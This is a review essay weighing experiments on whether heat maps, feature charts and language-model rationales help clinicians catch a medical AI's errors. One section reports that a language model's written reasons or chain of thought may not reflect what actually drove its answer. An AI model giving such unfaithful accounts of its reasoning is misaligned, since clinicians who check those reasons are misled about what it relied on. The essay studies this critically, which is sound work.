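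Ghassemi and colleagues also put validation first, but for a different reason. They hold that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not decide about one patient, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. The user often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, and falls back on intuition. A recent review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), similarly argues that many explanation methods risk giving doctors something else to be uncertain about.

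Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainable AI, reply that hospitals can both validate a model thoroughly and require explanations. Explanations can also make validation more efficient by letting developers discard an implausible model before they test it on patients. They think Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to images, where a heat map marks a place but not what the network detected there. An entry in a medical record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that glucose was important to a prediction can consider whether that makes sense.

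This distinction is fair, but it again relies on the weak test of whether an explanation "makes sense". The bigger advantage of a medical record is that the doctor can check whether the glucose value is correct, when it was measured, and whether they had already considered it.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They think a complex model is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals allow only specialists to operate because the operator needs to understand how it can fail. Grote objects to the comparison because a model's performance carries over to new hospitals less reliably than the results of a drug trial. A different camera or a different mix of patients can make a model fail. He also argues that clinicians cannot tell when to override a model if they do not know whether its predictors fit with medical knowledge. But he accepts that transparency is neither necessary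 nor sufficient for a model to work well at other hospitals.

Checking the pneumonia model against past records would not have exposed the asthma problem, because asthmatic patients in those records did die less often. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit might have exposed it, but only by harming patients. Reading the rule exposed the problem sooner and without harming anyone.

Testing at other hospitals revealed serious problems with the COVID-19 networks before anyone looked at a heat map. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that such tests can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in any hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both the original data and the data from other hospitals, a network could do fairly well on both without detecting the disease.

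The defenders of explanation are therefore right that validation alone is not enough. In both examples, however, researchers found the problem by studying a whole model before clinicians relied on it. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for this. Neither example shows that explanations help a clinician decide about one patient. The better argument for explanations at the bedside is that validation measures how a model performs across many patients, so it cannot reveal that the laboratory mixed up a particular patient's blood sample.

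An accurate model is also of little use if staff do not act on its output. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. It was faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer cases, but gave no explanations. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not. Hildt suggests the lack of explanations may have been one reason, but she also mentions poor training and a fairly high number of false alerts. Nobody has studied which of these mattered, and it is hard to imagine what explanation a dispatcher could have used during such a call.

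Under an intensive-care framework from 2025, based on interviews with 16 people, most of them clinicians, a decision can be reasonable without an explainable model. Under this framework, clinicians should weigh medical knowledge, the particular patient, the family's goals and what they themselves know about the model. The information interviewees most consistently wanted was how the model had performed on patients in their own unit. Many did not notice that two explanations the interviewers showed them contradicted each other. Some assumed that the model must have information they lacked.

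The framework is right that a clinician can decide reasonably without an explanation, since the 17% for the sepsis patient came from two estimates and a base rate. But everyone in those interviews also wanted to know which inputs the model used, which many people would call part of an explanation. *From principles to practice* (2026), a guide to governing clinical AI, includes it by defining explainability as whatever information a user needs to understand an output, verify it and limit their reliance on it. A list of inputs is much simpler than a SHAP chart, and developers can produce such a list for any model that works from a patient's record. For the sepsis patient, the list would be enough to prompt the clinician to look at the lactate again, or to show that the model had no information about the seizure.

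## Do feature weights and heat maps help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones?

A heat map centred on a letter in the corner of an X-ray is a good reason to disregard the prediction, but it protects the patient only if the clinician notices the problem and acts on it. To test whether clinicians do, researchers need to show them some wrong predictions and compare those who see explanations with those who see only the predictions. Some experiments have done both. Others have measured how much clinicians trust or agree with a model, which is easier but cannot show whether they catch its errors.

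### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. The descriptions included symptoms, the physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) was a cause. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

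The clinicians judged two patients without help, and their accuracy was 73.0%. For six more patients, they also saw a model's rating of how likely each cause was. The ratings came from a standard model for three of these patients and from deliberately biased models for the other three, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heat map with each rating. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

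| Model | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the damage from the biased models (2.2 in the table, because of rounding). The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps could have undone nearly two-thirds of the damage or added to it. Because the experiment leaves room for a modest benefit, the University of Michigan's news release *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) goes too far when it says that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice even with an explanation. The experiment does rule out full protection, since clinicians who saw the heat maps still lost somewhere between 4.9 and 13.2 points.

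In the used-car experiment, people with the fullest display followed more of both the right and the wrong advice. The heat maps also don't seem to have had this effect on clinicians. If they had, clinicians' accuracy with the biased models should have fallen further with heat maps than without. It fell slightly less, though this could be chance.

The heat maps showed signs that a model was unreliable, as two examples published by the University of Michigan illustrate. One came from the standard model and highlighted part of the left lung in a patient with pneumonia, which is where a doctor would look. The other came from a network that had learned to predict age, although the researchers presented its output as a rating for pneumonia. It highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, where bone density indicates age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did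 not have it.

In the University of Michigan release, Sarah Jabbour said the problem was that clinicians must understand both the explanation and its message. To do this, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what the network relied on, recognise that bone is not evidence of pneumonia, conclude that the rating is worthless, and then diagnose the patient as if they had never seen it. We can't tell from accuracy scores which step failed. The clinicians were not radiologists, and on an X-ray taken from the front the spine lies between the lungs, so a coloured patch there may have looked roughly right. Saporta and colleagues found that heat maps from good networks often miss the disease too, so even an experienced user might have ignored a misplaced one.

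This bias was also easier to see than many others. Clinicians might do worse with a subtler fault, such as a network relying on the sharpness of the whole image, which would have given no such clue. They might do better with more practice, since each saw only three patients with biased ratings and had little chance to learn what a suspicious heat map looks like. The clinicians did not diagnose the same patients before seeing the ratings, so the results can't be used to calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

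### Help for some clinicians and harm for others

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues at Oxford asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

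Each participant went through 65 images three times, with at least a day between sessions. They worked alone in the first session, with the model's estimate in the second, and with the estimate and an explanation in the third. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images. The explanation showed the closest matches, with heat maps, in the form "this looks like that".

The average error was 23.5 days for participants working alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimates. The 1.4-day improvement after the explanation was added could easily be chance. Nicolson and colleagues list the change for each of the ten participants, and these figures give a rough 95% interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening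 of 1.7 days.

Six participants improved when they saw the explanations and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. For five participants, the paper also describes how often they agreed with the model, meaning that their estimate fell within the model's range of about two weeks.

| Participant | Agreement, estimate only | Agreement, with explanation | Change in average error (days) |
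|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | −7.1 |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | −7.1 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | −1.1 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.4 |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | +4.4 |

Participant 0 said seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust, and began to agree with it nearly every time. Participant 8 said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped revealing the model's predictions. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so anyone who followed it more would tend to improve. That seems to explain much of what happened to these two. It does not explain participant 1, who improved as much as participant 0 while still disagreeing with the model most of the time.

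The two reliance rates can be calculated only when answers are either right or wrong, whereas estimates of age vary in how close they are to the true age. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compared the model's error on each image with the error in the participant's own first estimate. They counted reliance as appropriate if the participant moved towards a model estimate that was better than their own, or did not move towards one that was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases when participants saw only the model's estimate and 69.2% when they also saw the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, participants failed to move towards a better estimate about twice as often as they moved towards a worse one.

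This measure combines the two kinds of success, so even a clear rise would not have shown that the explanations helped people spot the model's mistakes.

Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve (correlation 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that people knew whether the explanations were helping them, but acknowledge that earlier studies found otherwise. In one, doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not match its influence on their prescribing. A hospital could not use these ratings to decide who should see explanations, because participants gave them only after finishing. Nothing recorded beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out a link.

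The explanations always came in the last session, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The explanations may also have been poorly suited to the task. One participant complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", and no participant had used heat maps to read images before. Confidence still rose slightly when the explanations appeared, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but trust in the model did not rise.

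### Annotations on brain scans

A larger experiment gave clinicians something easier to check. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 people to look for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. Fifty were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which summarizes the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

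Everyone read the same 50 scans three times, in separate sessions: alone, with an AI system's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The order varied at random, which avoids the problem of practice in the Oxford study. The system's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Yesil reports that with correct, annotated advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as when people read the scan alone (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). Someone who was right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time.

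That figure measures the combined effect of the answer and the annotations, because the comparison is with no AI at all. It also covers only correct advice, so it suggests that relative AI reliance was high enough to be useful but does not measure relative self-reliance.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that underreliance did more damage than overreliance. If this holds in hospitals, it is important, because most warnings about medical AI concern overreliance. But the balance of errors depends partly on how often the advice is right. Suppose a reader rejects 10% of right advice and accepts 30% of wrong advice. If 40 of 50 pieces of advice are right, the reader makes four errors from underreliance and three from overreliance, despite being three times as likely to err when the advice is wrong. If only 30 are right, the same reader makes three errors from underreliance and six from overreliance.

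A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would care about both errors, but only overreliance can make its patients worse off than they are now. In that case the reader was right before accepting the system's wrong answer, so the system caused the mistake. A reader who misses a bleed and then rejects the system's correct answer would have missed it without the system too.

There is other evidence that clinicians often ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) describes simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals gave their own answer before seeing an AI system's. The six kinds of task included knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and rejecting good advice was more common than accepting bad advice. The simulations did not test whether explanations would have helped.

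Annotations are easier to check than most heat maps because the reader can look at the marked spot and decide whether there is blood there. Fok and Weld used their maze to illustrate this kind of check. It can expose a false alarm, but it helps little when the system misses a bleed, because the system then marks nothing. Checking also takes time. Yesil reports that people were about 1.8 seconds faster per scan with correct annotated advice than alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

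Marking a spot on an image may also make wrong advice more persuasive. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, some of it wrong. One group saw explanations that pointed to a specific area, and the other saw explanations based on typical examples. The researchers warn that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area. The gain that Gaube and colleagues found with correct advice may therefore come with a loss when the advice is wrong, and a hospital would need to measure both.

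Explanations may also help less experienced clinicians more, because someone who already knows where to look gains less from a mark on the image. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and others in which explanations helped physicians who were not radiologists, while the radiologists did not improve significantly.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Treatment decisions, unlike most diagnoses, often have no right answer that researchers can establish, and a clinician can accept some of a recommendation and reject the rest. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis, taken from real hospital records. An AI system recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

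The clinicians received no recommendation for the first patient, a plain-text recommendation for the second, a recommendation with a SHAP chart for the third, and a recommendation with a chart comparing five possible treatments for the fourth. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the system's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

On seven-point scales, the clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than without it, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But the chart hardly changed their decisions. They chose the same changes to both treatments as the system about 42% of the time with or without the chart, compared with 33% when they had not seen a recommendation. With 24 decisions per version, the difference between 42% and 33% is about two decisions.

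One reason may be that the SHAP chart showed which measurements had placed the patient in a group, not why the system recommended the treatment. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the treatment with the best estimated results for the patient's group. One clinician who looked at the chart asked why low blood urea should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart didn't explain this, and the clinician went against the recommendation.

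The average agreement also hid very different ways of using the advice:

- Seven clinicians never let it change a decision.
- Twelve weighed its parts separately, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation.
- Three either followed it completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were.
- Two accepted at least some of it every time.

Clinicians who negotiated accepted the advice on one treatment but not the other in 14 of their 36 decisions. Some agreed with the plan but changed its timing. One would have started with fluids and added vasopressors only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours.

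Neither reliance rate can describe these decisions. Even if researchers scored fluids and vasopressors separately, they would need to know the right dose of each, which nobody knows. It is also unclear whether partial acceptance is good for patients. A clinician who drops the unsafe half of a recommendation improves it, but if the two treatments work best together, giving only one could lose the benefit.

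Counting agreement also fails to show whether clinicians respond to a conflict by gathering more information, which may be the most useful response. Eleven of the clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the system disagreed about fluids, they would raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound, which help show whether more fluid would do any good. Advice that prompts such a test could improve care even if the clinician then rejects the advice. The experiment could not measure this benefit because it used only patient records.

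### Trust, acceptance and agreement

Several recent studies compare kinds of explanation by measuring which one clinicians accept or prefer. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood products before surgery, first alone and then after seeing a system's recommendation. The recommendation came by itself, with a SHAP explanation, or with a clinical explanation. They accepted it most readily with the clinical explanation. Those who accepted the recommendations more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

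This is useful to developers who want people to use their system, but accepting a recommendation is only good when the recommendation is right. The clinicians made decisions before and after receiving the advice, so researchers could calculate the two reliance rates if they also separated right recommendations from wrong ones.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The three were a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a rule, which lists conditions that are enough to produce the prediction. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians saw all three for each of five patients.

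The participants rated how much each explanation had increased their trust, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also came first for understanding the model. Before and after each explanation, participants ranked the five measurements they thought most important. Attributions changed an average of 0.81 places in the ranking, compared with 0.68 for rules and 0.54 for counterfactuals.

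Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attributions first, but the differences are small. The attributions also showed five to seven measurements, because they included any that appeared in the other explanations, while counterfactuals and rules averaged fewer than four. A longer list gives people more reasons to revise a ranking of five, so display length may explain part of the result.

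The study also cannot show whether any of the three helps clinicians catch errors. The model rated all five patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high risk, so more trust was appropriate in these cases. If attributions raised trust just as much for patients whom the model had wrongly flagged, they could lead clinicians to accept its errors.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) included wrong predictions. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten patients who had come to the emergency department with COVID-19. Models had predicted whether each patient needed to stay in hospital. The clinicians saw three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that approximated the model for similar patients, and a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that links the inputs by probabilities. The clinicians preferred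 SHAP overall, though emergency doctors liked the decision tree nearly as much.

Each clinician saw ten predictions, five of them wrong, and the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Out of every 100 answers, 50 were about wrong predictions, and the clinicians disagreed with the model in 14. Even if all 14 disagreements were about wrong predictions, the clinicians accepted 36 of those 50, or 72%.

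Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, and suggest that explanations may encourage it. Automation bias is plausible, but the experiment cannot support the claim that explanations encourage it, because nobody saw the predictions without explanations. The clinicians might have agreed just as often with a bare prediction. They also did not record their own view first, so some may have made the same mistakes as the model without being influenced by it.

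Two features of the experiment probably made agreement more likely. The right predictions always came first, so the clinicians had seen five sensible answers before the first mistake. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which was not always the only reasonable choice. The two clinicians who were interviewed seemed to find the patients with wrong predictions harder to judge than the others. Agreeing with the model about a borderline patient is a much less serious error than sending home someone who is obviously ill.

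Clinicians' stated trust can also differ from their actions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study from October 2026 in which most participants were nurses, found that people trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. They could recognise bad advice to some extent, but often not well enough to reject it, which a questionnaire about trust alone would not have shown.

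### What the reviews have found

Reviews of this research have had few strong studies to draw on. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, covered 57 studies. Eleven reported that clinicians' trust matched how well the AI performed, and the review links this to relevant explanations, signals of the model's certainty and feedback on its performance. But in three of these, clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much, especially when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

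One experiment in the review deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations scored higher overall, with credit given for agreeing with correct recommendations and for rejecting incorrect ones. This is encouraging, but the score combines two abilities that the reliance rates measure separately.

However, Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse. The results may differ because the tasks and explanations differ. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at it, but has no similar way to check a stated reason for preferring one antidepressant to another.

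*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, rated only 8 of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and not all of those 8 address whether explanations help clinicians. The most rigorous, according to the review, randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. Another study surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for trust and clarity, but it did not test their decisions.

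In the most informative of the eight for this purpose, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI system's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The last increase was not statistically significant. As with the Oxford sonographers, more than four-fifths of the total improvement came from the prediction.

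The heat maps may still have been useful, because average accuracy does not always reveal changes in the two reliance rates. If the model was right about most of the scans, the few it got wrong would also have had little weight in the average.

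## Do written explanations from language models work better?

A written rationale explains a prediction in prose. Unlike a heat map, it can name a finding, such as a mole's irregular border. Language models can now write one for almost any prediction. How far a clinician can rely on it depends partly on which model made the prediction and which wrote the reasons.

### Two ways to produce a written rationale

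Developers can ask a separate language model to justify another model's prediction. In an early example, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023, *Deciphering Diagnoses*) showed three experienced doctors a language model's explanations of diagnoses that a doctor or another model had already made. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often after reading the explanations, although between 5% and 30% of the language model's outputs contained potential errors.

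A language model used this way usually has no access to the other model's calculations. It receives the patient's data and the answer, and writes reasons that would fit. If asked to justify the 30% estimate for the sepsis patient, it would probably mention the lactate of 3.0 and the heart rate of 110, which textbooks link to severe infection. It might well leave out the blood culture order, which raised the estimate more than the heart rate did but isn't a medical reason to expect sepsis. The clinician would then not learn about the input that gave them the most reason to doubt the estimate.

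A heat map can be better than a written explanation at showing what a model relied on. Heat maps revealed that COVID-19 networks were relying on letters at the edge of the X-ray. A language model told to justify the same predictions would probably have described the lungs instead.

In the other arrangement, the language model makes the diagnosis itself and gives its reasons. If it writes them after the answer, they may again be a justification for something already decided. But many models write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This text becomes part of the model's input for the answer, so it can affect the answer in a way a later justification cannot.

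A language model's written explanation may not describe its reasoning fully or accurately. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a position paper from November 2026, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can make answers more accurate, but they cite studies in which it did not reflect how the model reached its answer. They add that users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

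One way to test a rationale is to change part of the input and see whether the stated reasons account for the effect. Suppose a referral letter mentions that a senior doctor suspects melanoma, and the model diagnoses melanoma, citing the mole's border and colour. If deleting the mention of the doctor's suspicion changes the diagnosis to a harmless mole, the rationale left out something that affected the diagnosis, and a clinician could not have known this from reading the original rationale.

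Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. This goes too far if the reasons mention something the clinician can check. Their argument is stronger when a clinician wants to override a prediction because its stated reasons are bad, since the prediction may have been based on something else.

### Skin diagnoses by physicians and lay people

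The largest of the recent experiments used the first arrangement. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that Nature Medicine published in August 2026, reports an experiment in which 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public each judged 12 photographs of skin. The lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, with a model that was right on 10 of the 12. The physicians had the much harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses. Their model could recognise 34 conditions and was right about 79% of the time, because the researchers had chosen the images to produce roughly that accuracy.

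Participants saw one of four kinds of assistance, chosen at random:

- the prediction with the model's confidence, and no explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written rationale by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can read images

The prompt gave GPT-4V the other model's diagnosis, asked for the reasons behind it, and limited the answer to signs GPT-4V was certain of, which left it no opportunity to disagree.

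About half the participants judged each image on their own before seeing the AI's prediction. The table shows how their accuracy then changed, in percentage points. For physicians, an answer counts as correct if the first diagnosis on their list was right.

| Assistance | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all images | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
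| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Lay people gained most from the written rationales overall, but only because the model was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, the rationale added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but the two together are unlikely to be. If both effects stayed the same, the rationales would help more than the bare prediction only with a model that was right more than about 58% of the time.

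Poor rationales persuaded lay people too. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the model was right but they had rated its explanation poor, lay people gained 9 to 12 points more from a written rationale than from a heat map or similar images.

The rationales for wrong predictions were hard to fault. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, it mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, citing the mismatched shape of the mole's two halves. Moles of this kind are often irregular, so someone who checked the image might have found the statement true and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

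A language model that has to justify a label it is given may give reasons that sound almost as sensible when the label is wrong as when it is right. If so, those reasons are little evidence that the label is right.

The physicians showed the opposite pattern, gaining most from the prediction alone and least from the written rationale. The 8.1-point difference between the two could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better. Written rationales also came last when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the physician's top three counted, but heat maps came first on that measure.

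The rationales may have helped physicians judge how reliable their own answers were. Among physicians who saw them, the more confident ones tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.49), whereas confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated without AI (0.08). But nearly all physicians did badly without AI, so their accuracy varied little, which may explain the weak correlation.

### Did the physicians resist the model's errors?

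When the model was wrong, no type of assistance changed the physicians' accuracy by more than about two points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

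Without AI, these physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if they had abandoned every correct judgement. Lay people's accuracy started at 69.7%, so it could have fallen much further.

Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions on average. If the physicians were as accurate on those images as on the rest, only about one in four would have had any correct judgement to abandon.

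Wrong predictions lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 to 21.1 points. That is roughly 21% to 30% of their correct judgements, assuming they too were as accurate on those images as on others. If physicians were as easy to mislead and lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 2.4 to 3.5 points. The experiment could not reliably detect a fall that small, because it had only about 19 physicians for each kind of assistance among those who judged first.

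Accuracy also misses the most likely way for a physician to follow the model's error in this task, which is to switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. If a rash is eczema, a physician who first diagnoses psoriasis and then accepts the model's suggestion of Lyme disease is wrong both times, so the score stays the same even though the treatment might change. Counting how often the final diagnosis matches the model's wrong one would reveal these cases.

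Xu and colleagues try to account for task difficulty by comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. They call a participant deferential if that person answered correctly only on images the model got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0).

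However, this label does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the model's wrong predictions and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing every image the model got wrong. Medical students probably know less about skin disease, so more of them would get the label even if they were no more willing to follow the model. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

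The results show more clearly that physicians rejected good advice. For the study's four main conditions, the model was right about 80% of the time, but after seeing its prediction the physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 33% of the time. They therefore failed to put it first in at least 58% of the cases where the model had supplied it. The correct diagnosis was in their top three about 60% of the time, so some of them had listed it second or third. People who are slow to adopt a model's suggestions will be misled less often, even if they can't recognise which suggestions are wrong.

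The experiment therefore does not show whether physicians are as gullible as lay people. Relative self-reliance is the direct measure of this, but this task had too few correct first judgements to estimate it well. A better test would use cases that physicians get right about 70% of the time on their own.

The other half of the participants saw the AI's prediction before they first judged the image, then judged it again with the prediction hidden. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of people who had judged first. The share who counted as deferential was higher by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who saw written rationales, but these differences were not statistically significant. They are suggestive at best, though Xu and colleagues treat them as clear evidence that clinicians should judge first.

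### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In a randomised experiment that used the second arrangement, written reasons did much better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older model by the time of the experiment in late 2025, in one of three formats:

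- a plain diagnosis with at most a brief reason
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis than among those working alone, and 2.5 points higher with the list, but both differences could be chance. With the step-by-step reasoning, it was 12.2 points higher (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The step-by-step group was also 7.2 points more accurate than the plain-diagnosis group, though the interval for that difference (0.3 to 14.2) almost includes zero.

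Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right, but the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 was correct in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 15 for the plain format and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the one extra correct diagnosis over the plain format could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

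They tried to remove this difference in two ways. After they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. When they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. This comparison left out many cases, including those where the advice could have made the most difference, so it does not rule out a benefit.

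The next table shows how often the radiologists' final diagnosis matched the model's. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one.

| Format | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% (all incorrect) |

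Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning gave its wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them catch errors. The reasoning looks much better when compared with the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five options makes people less likely to think of a sixth. But the list also put the wrong diagnosis first in more cases, and those wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting.

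When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it slightly more often if the step-by-step explanation was incorrect than if it was correct. If they had been using the explanation to check the diagnosis, we would expect faulty reasoning to make some of them doubt it. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis themselves and paid little attention to the explanation.

These radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate the two reliance rates. The model alone was also more accurate than any of the groups, so a format could improve results just by persuading radiologists to follow the model more often.

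The two experiments can't establish that written reasons help only when the diagnosing model writes them, because the experiments also differed in specialty, difficulty and the length of the text. In both, the apparent advantage or disadvantage of written reasons compared with a bare prediction is uncertain.

### Reasons that come with sources

Some newer systems are agentic, meaning they can use tools such as a literature search, a clinical calculator or an image analyser. They can show the clinician what each tool returned, which gives the clinician something to check besides the model's own text.

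*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman with palpitations, a pulse of 194 and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, a model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it identified the asthma, searched for guidance, found that adenosine could dangerously narrow her airways, and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor can ask the patient about her asthma and read the guideline, and as with Fok and Weld's maze, these checks work however the model reached its answer.

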